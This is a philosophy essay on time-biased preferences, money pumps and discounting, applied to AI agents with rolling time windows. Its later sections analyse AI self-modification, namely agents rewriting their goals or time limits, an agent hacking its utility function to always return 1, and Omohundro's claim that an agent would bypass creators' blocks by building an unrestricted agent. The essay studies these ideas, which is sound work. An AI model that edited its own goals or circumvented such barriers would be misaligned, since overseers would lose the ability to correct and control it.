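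The shortest window is the easiest to defend. Parfit thinks it is not irrational to care more about what one is feeling now, because one's relation to present feelings is more direct than to feelings at other times. Podgorski adds that on some theories of time, only present experiences are actually felt. These points might support special concern for the present step, but they give no reason to care as much about the fifth day as about today and not at all about the sixth.

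### Pains that are already over

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, presents the best-known case of future bias. A patient wakes in hospital unable to remember the last few hours. A nurse says that the patient either had a ten-hour operation yesterday, without anaesthetic, or will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope to have had the ten-hour operation, although that would mean far more pain in their life. Parfit argues that anyone who finds this hope reasonable cannot criticise near bias by saying that timing never matters.

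Parfit argues that people's inability to change past pain does not explain why they care less about it. Prisoners who know that they will be tortured later in the day cannot prevent the torture either, but they do not treat it as though it were already over.

The two time limits also treat the past differently. An agent can ignore the past when it compares plans, but it may still hope that the past went well. Suppose the robot has lost its records and learns on Tuesday that it either made ten deliveries on Monday or will make five on Wednesday. It should hope for the ten on Monday if its goal is to make as many deliveries as possible up to Friday, but for the five on Wednesday if only the present day and the next four count. A rolling window therefore excludes past days as well as days too far in the future, and both exclusions violate neutrality about distance.

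Many philosophers reject near bias but accept future bias. Latham, Miller and colleagues call this combination "normative hybridism" in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (2024). Someone who holds this view would object to the far edge of a rolling window but not to the near edge. Greene and Sullivan argue in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too.

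Dougherty summarises one of their arguments, about a future-biased person who also wants to avoid regret. This person may turn down a large benefit now for a smaller one later, because they know that once the large benefit is over, they would wish they still had the smaller one to look forward to.

Dougherty gives a numerical example of such regret. Victoria can spend an hour sunbathing, which is worth 10 to her, or mowing the lawn, which is unpleasant (−10) but leaves her with a tidy lawn (15). She sunbathes, because mowing totals only 5. But she gives past pleasures and pains only a fifth of their original weight, so when the hour is over the sunbathing is worth 2. Mowing would now be worth 13, because the unpleasantness would count for −2 and the tidy lawn still for 15. She therefore regrets her choice, although nothing has surprised her.

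Defenders of future bias, such as Prior and Dorsey, can reply that this bias is more plausible than any argument against it. Dougherty accepts that no single argument is likely to settle the matter, but hopes that several together will.

Some defenders of future bias hold that time really passes, so that the past differs from the future in a way that left does not differ from right. Podgorski argues that this doesn't explain why the future should matter more. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past exists and the future does not yet, past pains should matter more. Future bias would fit better with a theory that the future exists and the past no longer does, but hardly anyone holds that theory. In the 1995 interview, Parfit also doubted that future bias could be justified even if time really passes.

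Other critics have looked for odd patterns in people's preferences. If people were future-biased about their own pains but not about other people's, this might suggest that the bias comes from emotion and not from reasons. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, tested this with 302 participants, who read about an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The astronaut either had eaten a favourite meal ten times in the past or would eat it once, the next day. For other participants, the meal was one the astronaut hated. Some participants imagined being the astronaut, and others judged on someone else's behalf. The study did not find the predicted difference between these two groups, so the case against future bias cannot rely on it. They did find a difference between good and bad events, which might support a new argument of the same kind.

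Latham and colleagues asked whether near bias and future bias might both depend on irrelevant features, such as whether an experience is a sensation or a mood. They cite earlier evidence that people who have one bias tend to have the other, which suggests a shared cause. If the biases do depend on irrelevant features, one could argue against them without assuming that timing is always irrelevant. But that argument would not apply to a rolling window that treats every kind of outcome alike.

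## Whether a rational agent must agree with its later selves

Someone who thinks that basic desires need no reasons can still object to a rolling window on practical grounds. An agent whose rankings change as the clock advances may pay to change its plan and then pay again to change it back. A series of offers that leads to this is called a "money pump". Money pumps are easy to construct, but philosophers disagree about whether they show that the agent is irrational.

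### Two tickets

Suppose an agent with a two-step window holds ticket B, which pays 11 at step 3. At step 1, a trader offers ticket A, which pays 10 at step 2, in exchange for B and a fee of 1. The window covers steps 1 and 2, so the agent values A at 10 and B at nothing. A naive agent accepts. At step 2, the window covers steps 2 and 3, so the agent values B at 11 and A at 10. The trader offers to swap the tickets back for a fee of 0.5, and the agent accepts again. It now holds B, as it did at the start, but has paid 1.5 in fees.

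The trader could charge much more, because the agent would pay nearly 10 for the first swap and nearly 1 for the second, almost as much in total as B pays. An agent with a fixed deadline would never swap back. With a deadline at step 2, it would buy A and keep it. With a deadline at step 3, it would keep B from the start.

To get from this loss to a charge of irrationality, one needs five premises:

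1. At each step, the agent ranks the tickets by the weights its window gives them at that step.
2. It will pay a small fee for a ticket it ranks higher.
3. At step 1, it does not predict its choice at step 2.
4. Someone offers both swaps at suitable prices.
5. Preferences are irrational if they lead an agent into a certain loss that it could have avoided.

The change in ranking follows from the definition of a rolling window, and few people would deny that agents pay for what they prefer. The serious disagreements are about foresight, the trader, and whether a loss shows that the agent is irrational.

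### Foresight and paying for commitment

A sophisticated agent predicts at step 1 that it would swap back at step 2. It would pay 1.5 in fees for the two swaps and gain nothing inside its window, so it refuses the first swap, keeps B and receives 11.

Foresight works here because refusing the first swap also rules out the second. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives an example where foresight may not help. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but by Tuesday at only 0.2. On Monday she can trade 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday, and on Tuesday she can trade 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She accepts both offers and ends up with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

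Ahmed says Alice would accept both offers even if she saw them coming. That is true if Tuesday's offer will come whatever she does on Monday. Refusing Monday's offer would then leave her with 70 and 20, which on Monday she ranks below 50 and 50. But if refusing Monday's offer also prevented Tuesday's, she would refuse and keep her 60 and 60.

The same trap works on a sophisticated agent with a two-step window. Suppose it expects 60 at step 2 and 60 at step 3. At step 1, a trader offers it 10 more at step 2 for 30 less at step 3. At step 2, whether or not the agent accepted, the trader will offer 21 more at step 3 for 20 less at step 2. The agent will accept this offer because it will count both steps. At step 1, it counts only the first two steps, so it expects 50 at step 2 if it accepts the first offer and 40 if it refuses. It accepts, and ends up with 50 at step 2 and 51 at step 3 instead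 of 60 at each.

A sophisticated agent will also pay to restrict its later choices. Suppose the trader offers to exchange B for A irreversibly, for a fee of 2. At step 1, the agent values this offer at 10 − 2 = 8 and values keeping B at 0, so it accepts and ends up with 8 instead of 11.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a similar choice in ordinary life. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to charity once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He would like to accept, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

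Whether the lock-in is a loss depends on when one evaluates it. The table shows the value of each result under the agent's weights at each step.

| Result | Payments at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 | Value at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep B | 0, 0, 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Swap twice | −1, −0.5, 11 | −1.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Lock in A | −2, 10, 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Swapping twice is never better than keeping B, whichever step's weights you use, and it is worse at steps 1 and 2. Locking in A is better at step 1 and worse afterwards. The total over all three steps falls from 11 to 8, but the agent never counts steps 1 and 3 together, so it never accepts that total as its standard. The self at step 1 gains at the expense of the later selves, as one person might gain at the expense of another.

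### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent keeps to its plan, so it doesn't need to pay for a lock that has someone else enforce the plan. It pays 1 for the ordinary swap, refuses to swap back, and ends up with 9. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing as rational.

The usual objection is that the agent has no reason to follow its earlier plan when the time comes. At step 2 it can exchange ticket A, worth 10, for one worth 11 at a cost of 0.5. The reasons for keeping A depended on weights the agent no longer has. It might care about keeping its resolutions, but then its goal includes something besides the outcomes in its window.

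Compliance is easier to defend when both selves benefit. In the example with 60 at each step, refusing both offers is better for the agent than accepting both, whether judged by its weights at step 1 or at step 2. The self at step 1 would refuse the first offer if it could rely on the self at step 2 to refuse the second in return. But once the agent has refused the first offer, it would gain by accepting the second, if only by 1, so the objection applies again.

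### Selling what comes after the limit

An agent with a fixed deadline will also make trades that look foolish to others. Suppose its deadline is step 5 and it owns a bond that pays 100 at step 6. If the only buyer offers 0.01 at step 5, the agent sells. Anyone who counts all the steps sees a loss of 99.99, but by the agent's goal, it gains 0.01. It will never want the bond back, because the weight it gives each step doesn't change. The loss falls on whoever would have used the 100, such as the agent's operator.

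Weights that depend on distance from the present can let a trader exploit the person who holds them. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, imagines someone who minds cleaning the gutters today twice as much as cleaning them tomorrow, but hardly cares which of two neighbouring days they do it on a year from now. A gutter-cleaning firm could in principle profit from this change in preference as the date approaches.

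The agent with the rolling window sells distant goods just as cheaply, but it later wants them back. Suppose it has a two-step window and owns a ticket that pays 11 at step 4. At step 1 it would sell the ticket for 0.01. At step 3 the ticket is inside the window, and the agent would pay up to 11 to recover it. Foresight doesn't stop the sale, because at step 1 the cost of buying the ticket back also lies outside the window. A trader could buy every prize this way before it entered the window, then sell it back to the agent. An agent with a resetting limit is vulnerable too, because on the last step of one episode it would sell whatever it owned in the next, then buy it back when the new episode began.

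Unlike the double swap, these sales don't make every self worse off, because the self that sells gains its 0.01. The trader still ends up with most of what the agent owned.

### What a certain loss proves

Callender points out that to exploit an agent's change of mind, someone must know that it will happen and at what prices, and that people rarely meet anyone who does. But a firm can profit from changes of mind without knowing any individual customer. Ahmed mentions people who pay for a year's gym membership and then seldom go, though the economists who studied them suggested that overconfidence might explain this. If a robot's instruction is public, a trader can use it to work out the robot's prices.

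Pettigrew accepts that changing preferences can lead to a sure loss but denies that this makes the change irrational. For example, a friend might offer you a free ticket to *In the Heights* or, for a small payment, one to *Hamilton*. You pay for *Hamilton* in the morning, then change your mind in the afternoon and pay again to switch, so you have paid twice for a ticket you could have had for nothing. This can happen to anyone whose preferences change, whatever the reason. If being exploitable were enough to make someone irrational, every change of preference would be irrational.

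Pettigrew adds that no other preferences would do better in every situation. Someone who preferred *In the Heights* all day would avoid both payments. But if the friend offered a choice only in the morning, they would pick the musical that you liked less at the time. Similarly, in the ticket example, an agent with a deadline at step 3 would lose nothing to the trader. But if the trader made only the first offer, that agent would keep B, which is worth 0 by the weights that the agent with the window has at step 1. The agent with the window would get 9.

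Pettigrew thinks that inconsistent beliefs differ from changing preferences. Suppose you are 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. You would pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and you would accept £4 to owe £10 if Andi is under six feet. Together, these bets lose you at least £5 whatever Andi's height. Mathematical results show that some other set of confidence levels would serve you better on average across the bets you might face, however the facts turned out. Those results require a fixed scale for judging how well each bet went, and no such scale is available when preferences change.

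This is a good answer to the general claim that exploitable preferences are irrational. It is less convincing as a defence of swapping twice, because all of the agent's selves agree that the result is no better than keeping B, and two of them think it is worse.

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions rather than ordinary actions, and he uses this view to reject money-pump arguments. At step 1 the agent can decide whether to make the first swap, but it can't yet make the decision that belongs to step 2, so it never faces a single decision between keeping B and swapping twice. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2015) compares such cases to a tragedy whose protagonist can foresee that his own desires will ruin him.

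On this view, the sophisticated agent that ended up with 50 and 51 made no bad decision, since each was the best available at the time. The naive ticket holder's mistake was a false belief about what it would do at step 2. Correcting that belief would have saved it the 1.5 without changing its goal.

### Whether geometric discounting is the standard

Ahmed argues that rational preferences should be time-invariant as well as consistent over time. He proves that time-invariant preferences are exploitable unless they are also stationary. Only geometric discounting meets all of these requirements.

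Ahmed criticizes Parfit's suggestion that people may care less about later selves with whom they have fewer psychological connections, pointing out that different connections fade at different rates. In one deliberately exaggerated example, a person loses half of their memories and a fifth of their character traits each day, and weights the two equally. Their concern for the day after tomorrow is then 68% of their concern for tomorrow, but their concern for the following day is 72% of that. Similarly, a lump of polonium and uranium decays quickly while the polonium lasts and slowly afterwards. Because the decline in concern slows down, preferences that follow it are not stationary, and if they are also time-invariant, a trader can exploit them.

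A person could escape exploitation by growing more patient with age, which would break time invariance. Ahmed asks why the length of someone's past should affect how much they care about next week. Pettigrew answers that people are more closely connected to their next-day selves on some days than on others. The connection is closer on the day someone's first child is born, for example, because the memories will last. But he concedes that a person whose days were all alike could have invariant preferences, and that a trader could then exploit that person.

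Fixed deadlines lack invariance, so Ahmed's demand also rules them out. Someone who rejects rolling windows only because of money pumps can drop this demand and accept a fixed deadline.

Callender constructs what he thinks is the best case for geometric discounting and then rejects it. The case derives consistency from the threat of exploitation, and invariance from the argument that mere differences in timing are arbitrary. Callender objects that agreement with one's earlier self is often a strange thing to require. It would be odd to buy a bright orange car because one had preferred that colour ten years earlier, since tastes, information and values all change in that time.

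One might require only that a person's ultimate preferences stay constant. Someone who used to choose coffee ice cream and now chooses chocolate may always have wanted the flavour they would enjoy most. Callender replies that one could then redescribe any change as constancy, so nobody could test whether a person met the standard. The rolling-window agent in the ticket example could call its preferences constant because at every step it wants the next two steps to go well, but it would still pay the trader twice.

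But Callender's examples don't help that agent much. The car buyer has ten years of new experience, while the ticket holder has only moved from step 1 to step 2 without learning anything new.

In a later paper, *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023), Callender derives stationarity from two premises suggested by temporal neutrality. Greene accepts part of Callender's earlier argument, agreeing that if discounting is permissible at all, non-geometric discounting should be too. But Greene thinks no discounting is permissible, and so takes equal weights to be the standard.

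### Pain pumps

Similar arguments exist about future bias, which people usually can't act on because they can't change the past. In 2011, Dougherty found that it could still do harm, and *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* describes how in detail.

A patient knows they will have either a four-hour operation on Monday and a one-hour operation on Thursday, or a single three-hour operation on Thursday. They are strongly risk-averse, meaning they will accept some extra expected pain to make the worst case less bad. Before Monday, someone offers them a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if they have both operations and lengthens it by 31 minutes if they have only one. The patient takes it, because having both operations is the worst case.

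On Wednesday the patient has temporary amnesia and doesn't know whether the Monday operation happened. Being future-biased, they now care only about Thursday, so the worst case is the three-hour operation. They therefore take a second pill, which adds 30 minutes of pain on Thursday if they are in the two-operation case and removes 30 minutes otherwise. In both cases the two pills together add exactly one minute of pain. A strongly risk-averse agent with a window long enough to cover Monday to Thursday would also take both pills. An agent that still counted Monday's pain on Wednesday would refuse the second.

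Greene and Sullivan's argument has a similar structure, with the wish to avoid regret in place of risk aversion. Dougherty's 2015 paper adds a case in which future bias changes how a person trades pain for other goods. Victoria, the sunbather who gives past pain a fifth of its original weight, decides on Saturday that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be a fair contribution. On Sunday, after working five hours, she counts them as only one hour's contribution because they are now past. If she kept recalculating this way, she could go home only after 25 hours.

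All these arguments conclude that future bias is irrational, but that conclusion requires a further step. Future bias and strong risk aversion may be a bad combination even if neither is bad in itself. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* compares this to someone who prefers kangaroo mince to watermelon, watermelon to chocolate cake, and chocolate cake to kangaroo mince. Each preference is harmless on its own, but together they let a trader lead the person through a series of swaps back to where they started. Dougherty's argument treats such cycles as an exception because we can see why the preferences clash. The paper questions whether this exception is principled, and suggests that the right advice may just be to avoid certain combinations of preferences.

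In the ticket example, too, wanting A at step 1 and wanting B at step 2 cause a loss only in combination. But a person can give up risk aversion and remain future-biased, whereas an agent with a two-step window can't give up either of its ticket preferences without changing its goal. Both preferences follow from the same rule.

### Other times and other people

Suppose one person pays the trader 1 to exchange ticket B for A, then passes A to a second person, who pays 0.5 to exchange it back for B. Together they have wasted 1.5, but neither seems irrational, because they want different things. Several philosophers have asked why one agent at two times should be judged differently.

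In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared persons with times to argue against the theory that each person should do whatever is best for their own life as a whole. This theory is relative to persons, because it gives each of us special reason to care about ourselves, but neutral about times, because it requires us to care equally about all parts of our lives. Parfit argued that this combination is unstable. If I can ask why I should care as much about other people as about myself, I can also ask why I should care as much about what I will want later as about what I want now. A theory should therefore be relative to both persons and times, or to neither.

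If reasons are relative to both persons and times, an agent need not share its later selves' aims, just as it need not share other people's. Defenders of self-interest can reply that compensation supports trade-offs within a life but not between lives. The argument also applies only to goals that are relative to persons, such as an agent's goal of maximising its own reward. If a robot's goal is for as many deliveries as possible to be made, whoever makes them, Parfit's comparison gives it no reason to favour the present.

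In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden goes further and treats the relation between one person's selves at different times as no more important for rationality than the relation between different people. On his view, the attitudes you ought to have now don't directly depend on those you have at other times, and your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

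Part of Hedden's case comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a teletransporter in New York destroys a woman's body and creates two exact copies of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can work out what the Los Angeles copy ought to believe from her evidence alone. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality shouldn't mention personal identity.

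This seems to excuse people who change their minds for no reason. Hedden imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without new evidence. Hedden thinks Frank is irrational, but only because he must be misjudging his evidence at some of those hours, since the same evidence always supports the same beliefs. People who respond correctly to their evidence at each moment will have fairly stable beliefs as a by-product.

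*Time-Slice Rationality* deals only with belief and leaves preferences for later work. But Hedden's book, as quoted by Lenman in *Reasons without Humans*, claims that "All requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning that each concerns a single moment. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to explain his doubts that rationality requires consistency over time.

On this view, an agent with a rolling window can't be charged with inconsistency, and the view provides no other ground for criticizing it. Frank's evidence stays the same from hour to hour, so it can keep his beliefs steady. Nothing comparable keeps the ticket agent's ranking steady, unless some facts about which ticket is worth wanting don't depend on the agent's desires.

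Critics object that much of rational life takes time. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of finishing a degree, which requires choosing a subject and staying committed to it. Podgorski (2016) argues that some rational norms govern processes, such as reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments do not undermine them. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that such norms may exist, as long as they derive from more basic requirements that apply at a single moment.

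### Giving every self a say

Pettigrew proposes a middle way, in which an agent chooses by taking a weighted average of what its past, present and future selves value. The weights are hard to set. In one of his examples, Aneri has just begun training as a police officer. She still values independence at work but expects the job to make her value conformity more. If she always gives the most weight to her current self, she will now prefer a future with some independence and later prefer one with less. That shift is natural, but it leaves her as exploitable as the person with the theatre tickets.

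Giving every self the same weight at all times would prevent this. In the ticket example, adding up each row of the table gives 22 for keeping B, 20 for swapping twice and 18 for locking in A, so the agent keeps B. In general, every step after the first lies inside the windows of exactly two selves, the one at that step and the one before. Weighting the selves equally therefore weights all those steps equally, and the time limit disappears. With a fixed deadline, the selves agree about which dated outcomes count, so averaging their views does not change the deadline.

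Pettigrew rejects the idea that a person must give all their selves equal weight. He shares few memories, beliefs or values with his self of fifty years from now, and a theory that made him give that self equal weight would feel like an outside demand. An agent with a two-step window would have a stronger objection. Equal weights would require it, at step 1, to give up rewards it cares about for a prize at step 1,000, which has no weight in its goal.

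## What an agent would change its own time limit into

An agent that can rewrite its own goal does not need its later selves to agree with it, because it can decide what they will want. An agent with a two-step window could rewrite its goal at step 1 to stop its next self from overturning its plan. The rewrite would remove the window, and the replacement would depend on how the agent chose the new goal.

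Many AI researchers expect a capable agent to keep its goal unchanged. Omohundro explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a new goal would change everything the agent did from then on, so the agent best serves its present goal by keeping it. In an example from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists people who want it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) states the idea formally for agents that modify themselves only if this strictly increases the value they expect. Such an agent never chooses to change its utility function or the way it discounts the future.

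That can't be true of every kind of discounting. If an agent with a rolling window keeps the rule "count the next N steps", its later selves will pursue different dated outcomes. If it wants them to keep pursuing the outcomes it cares about now, it has to change the rule. Omohundro's own reasoning, applied at step 1, therefore implies that it should.

Omohundro allows exceptions. For example, an agent might add a taste for retribution to its goal and show the new goal to a rival so that the rival leaves it alone. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give a similar case, in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes itself dislike giving in to blackmail. They conclude that an agent may edit its goal when the edit makes other agents behave in ways the first agent prefers. They add that the later selves of an agent with inconsistent preferences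 are in some sense other agents.

### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

All this assumes that the agent has a reason now to care what it will pursue later. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires the agent to care. They argue that rationality in the narrow sense only requires agents to take the means to the goals they have. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has.

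One critic answers with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing at anything she wants at that point. But the critic says she was irrational on the first day, when she still had the goal and declined to take a necessary step towards it.

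Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and says the argument is not a prediction about what AI systems will do. Other critics replied that the argument applies only to extremely short-sighted agents. Southan thinks short-sightedness is irrelevant and that the dispute is about what it means to have a goal.

If a goal is a ranking of dated outcomes, though, the length of the time limit matters a lot. Marian has a reason to press the button if her ranking on the first day gives weight to a blue wall on the second. With a one-day window, her ranking gives no weight to the wall on the second day, so she can let the goal go without losing anything she cares about.

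### What makes an agent stable

Stuart Armstrong's *Closest stable alternative preferences* calls it "almost a theorem" that an expected utility maximiser is stable under self-modification. The result depends on several conditions, including that other agents care only about the agent's decisions, not its inner workings, and that the agent can trust itself.

Armstrong thinks the converse is somewhat stronger. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is under pressure to turn itself into one that behaves as if it did, because otherwise others can use it as a money pump. The pressure grows with the number of related decisions the agent faces, from none if it makes only one decision in its life to a lot if it makes trillions.

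An agent with a rolling window shows that the result needs a further condition. At every step, the agent maximises the expected total inside its window, so at any single moment it looks like an expected-utility maximiser. It is unstable because the function it maximises weights the same dated outcomes differently from one step to the next.

Armstrong asks what stable design each unstable agent would turn into. An agent could choose once among all possible policies, or ways of responding to whatever it might observe. An agent with a two-step window that makes this "ultra choice" at step 1 picks the resolute agent's policy. An agent could also keep its preferences but remember its past decisions, and act against those preferences whenever following them would lead to a pointless loss. In the ticket example, this agent would refuse to swap back.

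Real agents can't foresee every situation or store their whole history, so what they turn into also depends on their preferences about how to decide. Armstrong expects limits on memory, computing power and time horizon to lead to different results.

### Tying the limit to the date of the change

Miller and Yampolskiy give a method for making the edit. Their agent gives an outcome d days away a weight of 1/(1+d). On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it can choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

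Suppose the agent can edit itself on Monday. It would replace the weight with 1/(1+d+m), where m is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two payments are still worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

This works because d+m is the distance from the day of the edit to the outcome, which doesn't change as time passes. The edit turns weights based on distance into weights based on dates, and any list of weights based on dates passes the rescaling rule. Like the agent in Drouhin's example, this one grows more patient with age. Ninety-nine days after the edit, it values tomorrow almost as much as today.

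The same recipe makes a rolling window shrink. At step k, the window gives step t the weight f(t−k), where f is 1 for distances from 0 to N−1 and 0 beyond. If the agent edits itself at step s, then m = k−s, and the new weight is

f(t−k+m) = f(t−s).

The weight no longer depends on the evaluation time k. It is 1 for steps s to s+N−1 and 0 for every later step, so the rolling window has become a fixed deadline at step s+N−1. With a five-step window and an edit at step 3, the deadline is step 7, and the agent doesn't care what happens from step 8 on.

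At step s, the agent gives weight only to steps s to s+N−1. The new goal makes every later self maximise the total over exactly those steps, so no other goal could do better by the agent's weights at step s. Other goals could do equally well, because the agent at step s doesn't care what happens after the deadline, or what its later self will want then. It might let the counter m return to zero every N steps, which would produce a resetting limit with episodes of N steps. Or it might use later outcomes only to break ties. Convenience or accident may determine the agent's goal after the deadline, since the argument determines it only up to that point.

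The deadline also depends on when the agent makes the edit. If the delivery robot with the five-day window edits itself on Monday, its deadline is Friday, and it won't skip deliveries on Friday to visit the workshop. If it edits itself on Thursday, its deadline is the following Monday, and visiting the workshop on Friday results in five more deliveries by then than not visiting. Nothing about the deliveries makes either day a better deadline.

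An early edit can leave the agent's later selves worse off. For example, the agent that expected 60 at step 2 and 60 at step 3 ended up with 50 and 51 after accepting two offers. If it had edited itself at step 1, it would have accepted only the first offer and ended up with 70 and 30. That is the best result by its step 1 weights, but if it had kept its window, its step 2 self would have counted both steps and preferred 50 and 51.

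### Who has a reason to make the change

The benefit of an edit is the difference between what the agent could get if it kept acting on its present weights and what it will get if it makes no edit. In the payout example with a two-step window, the best available result at step 1 is 2/3. A sophisticated agent in the odd pattern expects only 1/2, so it would accept a loss of up to 1/6 to make the edit. In the even pattern it already expects 2/3, so it would accept no loss.

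A naive agent would also give up nothing for an edit, because it expects to take the 2/3 at step 2. But it will wait forever and get nothing, so it has the most to gain from an edit even though it sees no need for one. It might still adopt a fixed deadline by accident if the edit requires no sacrifice, because it would then be indifferent between making the edit and doing nothing.

An agent with a one-step window or a resetting limit has no reason to remove that limit, because it never overturns a plan it earlier preferred. However, it would also let someone else change the goal of its later selves for a very small reward.

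An agent that can modify itself therefore has an incentive to change its time limit only if that limit is a window of two or more steps, and the incentive is to move towards a fixed deadline. This might seem surprising, since most worries about self-modifying AI systems concern goals that grow.

### Two routes to a goal without a limit

Miller and Yampolskiy think that, by definition, an agent can't be content with its later self having different preferences, because if it were, those preferences would already be its own. This view leaves out agents that care how well their later selves do by those selves' own standards. Two simple ways to build this concern into a goal both remove the time limit.

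One option is to add up the windows of all the selves from step 1 onwards, as in the equal average that Pettigrew discusses. Each step's weight is then the number of windows it lies in, which is 1 for step 1, 2 for step 2, and so on up to N for step N. Every later step also has weight N, because one window begins and another ends each time.

The other is for each self to value the present step plus a fraction β of its successor's whole satisfaction, where β is between 0 and 1:

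V(k) = r(k) + β·V(k+1).

The successor's satisfaction V(k+1) includes a fraction of V(k+2), which includes a fraction of V(k+3), and so on. Writing this out gives

V(k) = r(k) + β·r(k+1) + β²·r(k+2) + β³·r(k+3) + …

This is geometric discounting with β in place of γ. Each self cares directly about only one step, but every step has a nonzero weight.

For an edit at step 1, with N = 3 and β = 0.5, the new goals give these weights:

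| New goal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline from the recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of all windows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chained concern | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | halves each step |

The summed weights are consistent only if the agent keeps counting its past selves. In the table, steps 3 and 5 have equal weight. If the agent recounted at step 3 and left out its two earlier selves, step 3 would have a weight of 1 and step 5 a weight of 3. It would then value a reward at step 3 a third as much as the same reward at step 5, and the same preference for the later reward would recur at every step where it recounted this way.

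Even with fixed weights, an agent with the summed goal can delay forever. From step 3 onwards, taking the payout at step t is worth 3t/(t+1), which rises from 2.25 at step 3 to 2.97 at step 99 and approaches 3 without reaching it. The agent's ranking of dates never changes, but no date is best because every later one is worth more. If the agent waits whenever waiting makes a better result available, it ends up with nothing, as the naive agent did. To avoid this, it needs a penalty for waiting or a rule such as accepting anything within 1% of 3, which would make it take the payout at step 99.

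Steady rewards that never end cause another difficulty, because one delivery a day forever and two a day forever both add up to infinity. Lattimore and Hutter say that one purpose of discounting is to avoid infinite totals.

Chained concern solves both problems. The totals are finite, and with β = 0.9 the agent takes 3/4 at step 3, as did the agent that faced a 10% chance of its deadline arriving after each step.

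In 1974 the American economist Robert Barro modelled chained concern in families. In his model, parents care about their own consumption and about how well off their children will be. The children care about their own children in the same way, so the family plans as if it would live for ever, although nobody in it cares directly about great-grandchildren. If parents cared only about what their children consumed, their concern would stop with their children. If some generation prefers to leave nothing to the next, the chain no longer determines how the family saves.

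Chained concern would also remove the moving horizon for the investor that Cohen and Elliott describe. An investor who shared in the satisfaction of tomorrow's self, instead of only predicting that self's decision, would care about everything that self cares about.

### What blocks these routes

An agent with a rolling window would choose neither of these goals by its own current weights. For the robot with the five-day window on Monday, visiting the workshop on Friday means losing ten deliveries and gaining nothing within the window. The robot would make that visit under either the summed goal or chained concern with β = 0.9, so by Monday's weights it would lose by adopting either one.

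Bargaining between the selves wouldn't help much. If each self had some influence on the new goal, the weight of a date would be the combined influence of all the selves whose windows include it. Equal influence would produce the summed weights, and giving all the influence to the self that makes the edit would produce a deadline. The editing self has no reason to share its influence, because it moves first and the later selves have little to offer in return.

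The unlimited goals therefore need a different starting point. Someone other than the agent might make the change, such as a designer who wants to remove the inconsistency and sees no reason to favour the first self. Or the agent might already care about its later selves' satisfaction as well as its own window. It would then have to do more than extend the window, because this mixture of goals is itself inconsistent. With a two-step window and β = 0.5, the weights at step 1 are 1, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and they keep halving after that. At step 1, the agent gives step 2 twice the weight of step 3, but at step 2 it gives step 3 one and a half times the weight of step 2. If it could have 10 at step 2 or 11 at step 3, it would plan at step 1 to take the 10, then change its mind at step 2 and wait for the 11.

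An agent that cares about its successor's satisfaction creates another risk once it can edit that successor. Everitt and colleagues study a "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future step by whatever goal it will have at that step. They prove that this agent does best by adopting a goal that every outcome fully satisfies. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function. It makes the function return 1 whatever happens, so its games no longer affect its utility.

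An agent with chained concern would face the same temptation if "satisfaction" meant success by the successor's own standards, whatever those were. Making the next self easy to please would take less effort than making the deliveries. The geometric formula avoids this only if its rewards are fixed, so that each self passes on a concern for deliveries rather than for contentment.

### Reasons to leave the limit alone

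Miller and Yampolskiy don't regard inconsistent preferences as irrational. Economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and contain no cycles and it acts on them, and their agent meets that standard at every moment. They list six reasons why it might not edit itself, at least at first. The simplest is that it can't, perhaps because its creators blocked access to its utility function. Omohundro doubts that such a barrier would hold, since a capable agent with a reason to change itself would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. For instance, it could build a second agent without the restriction.

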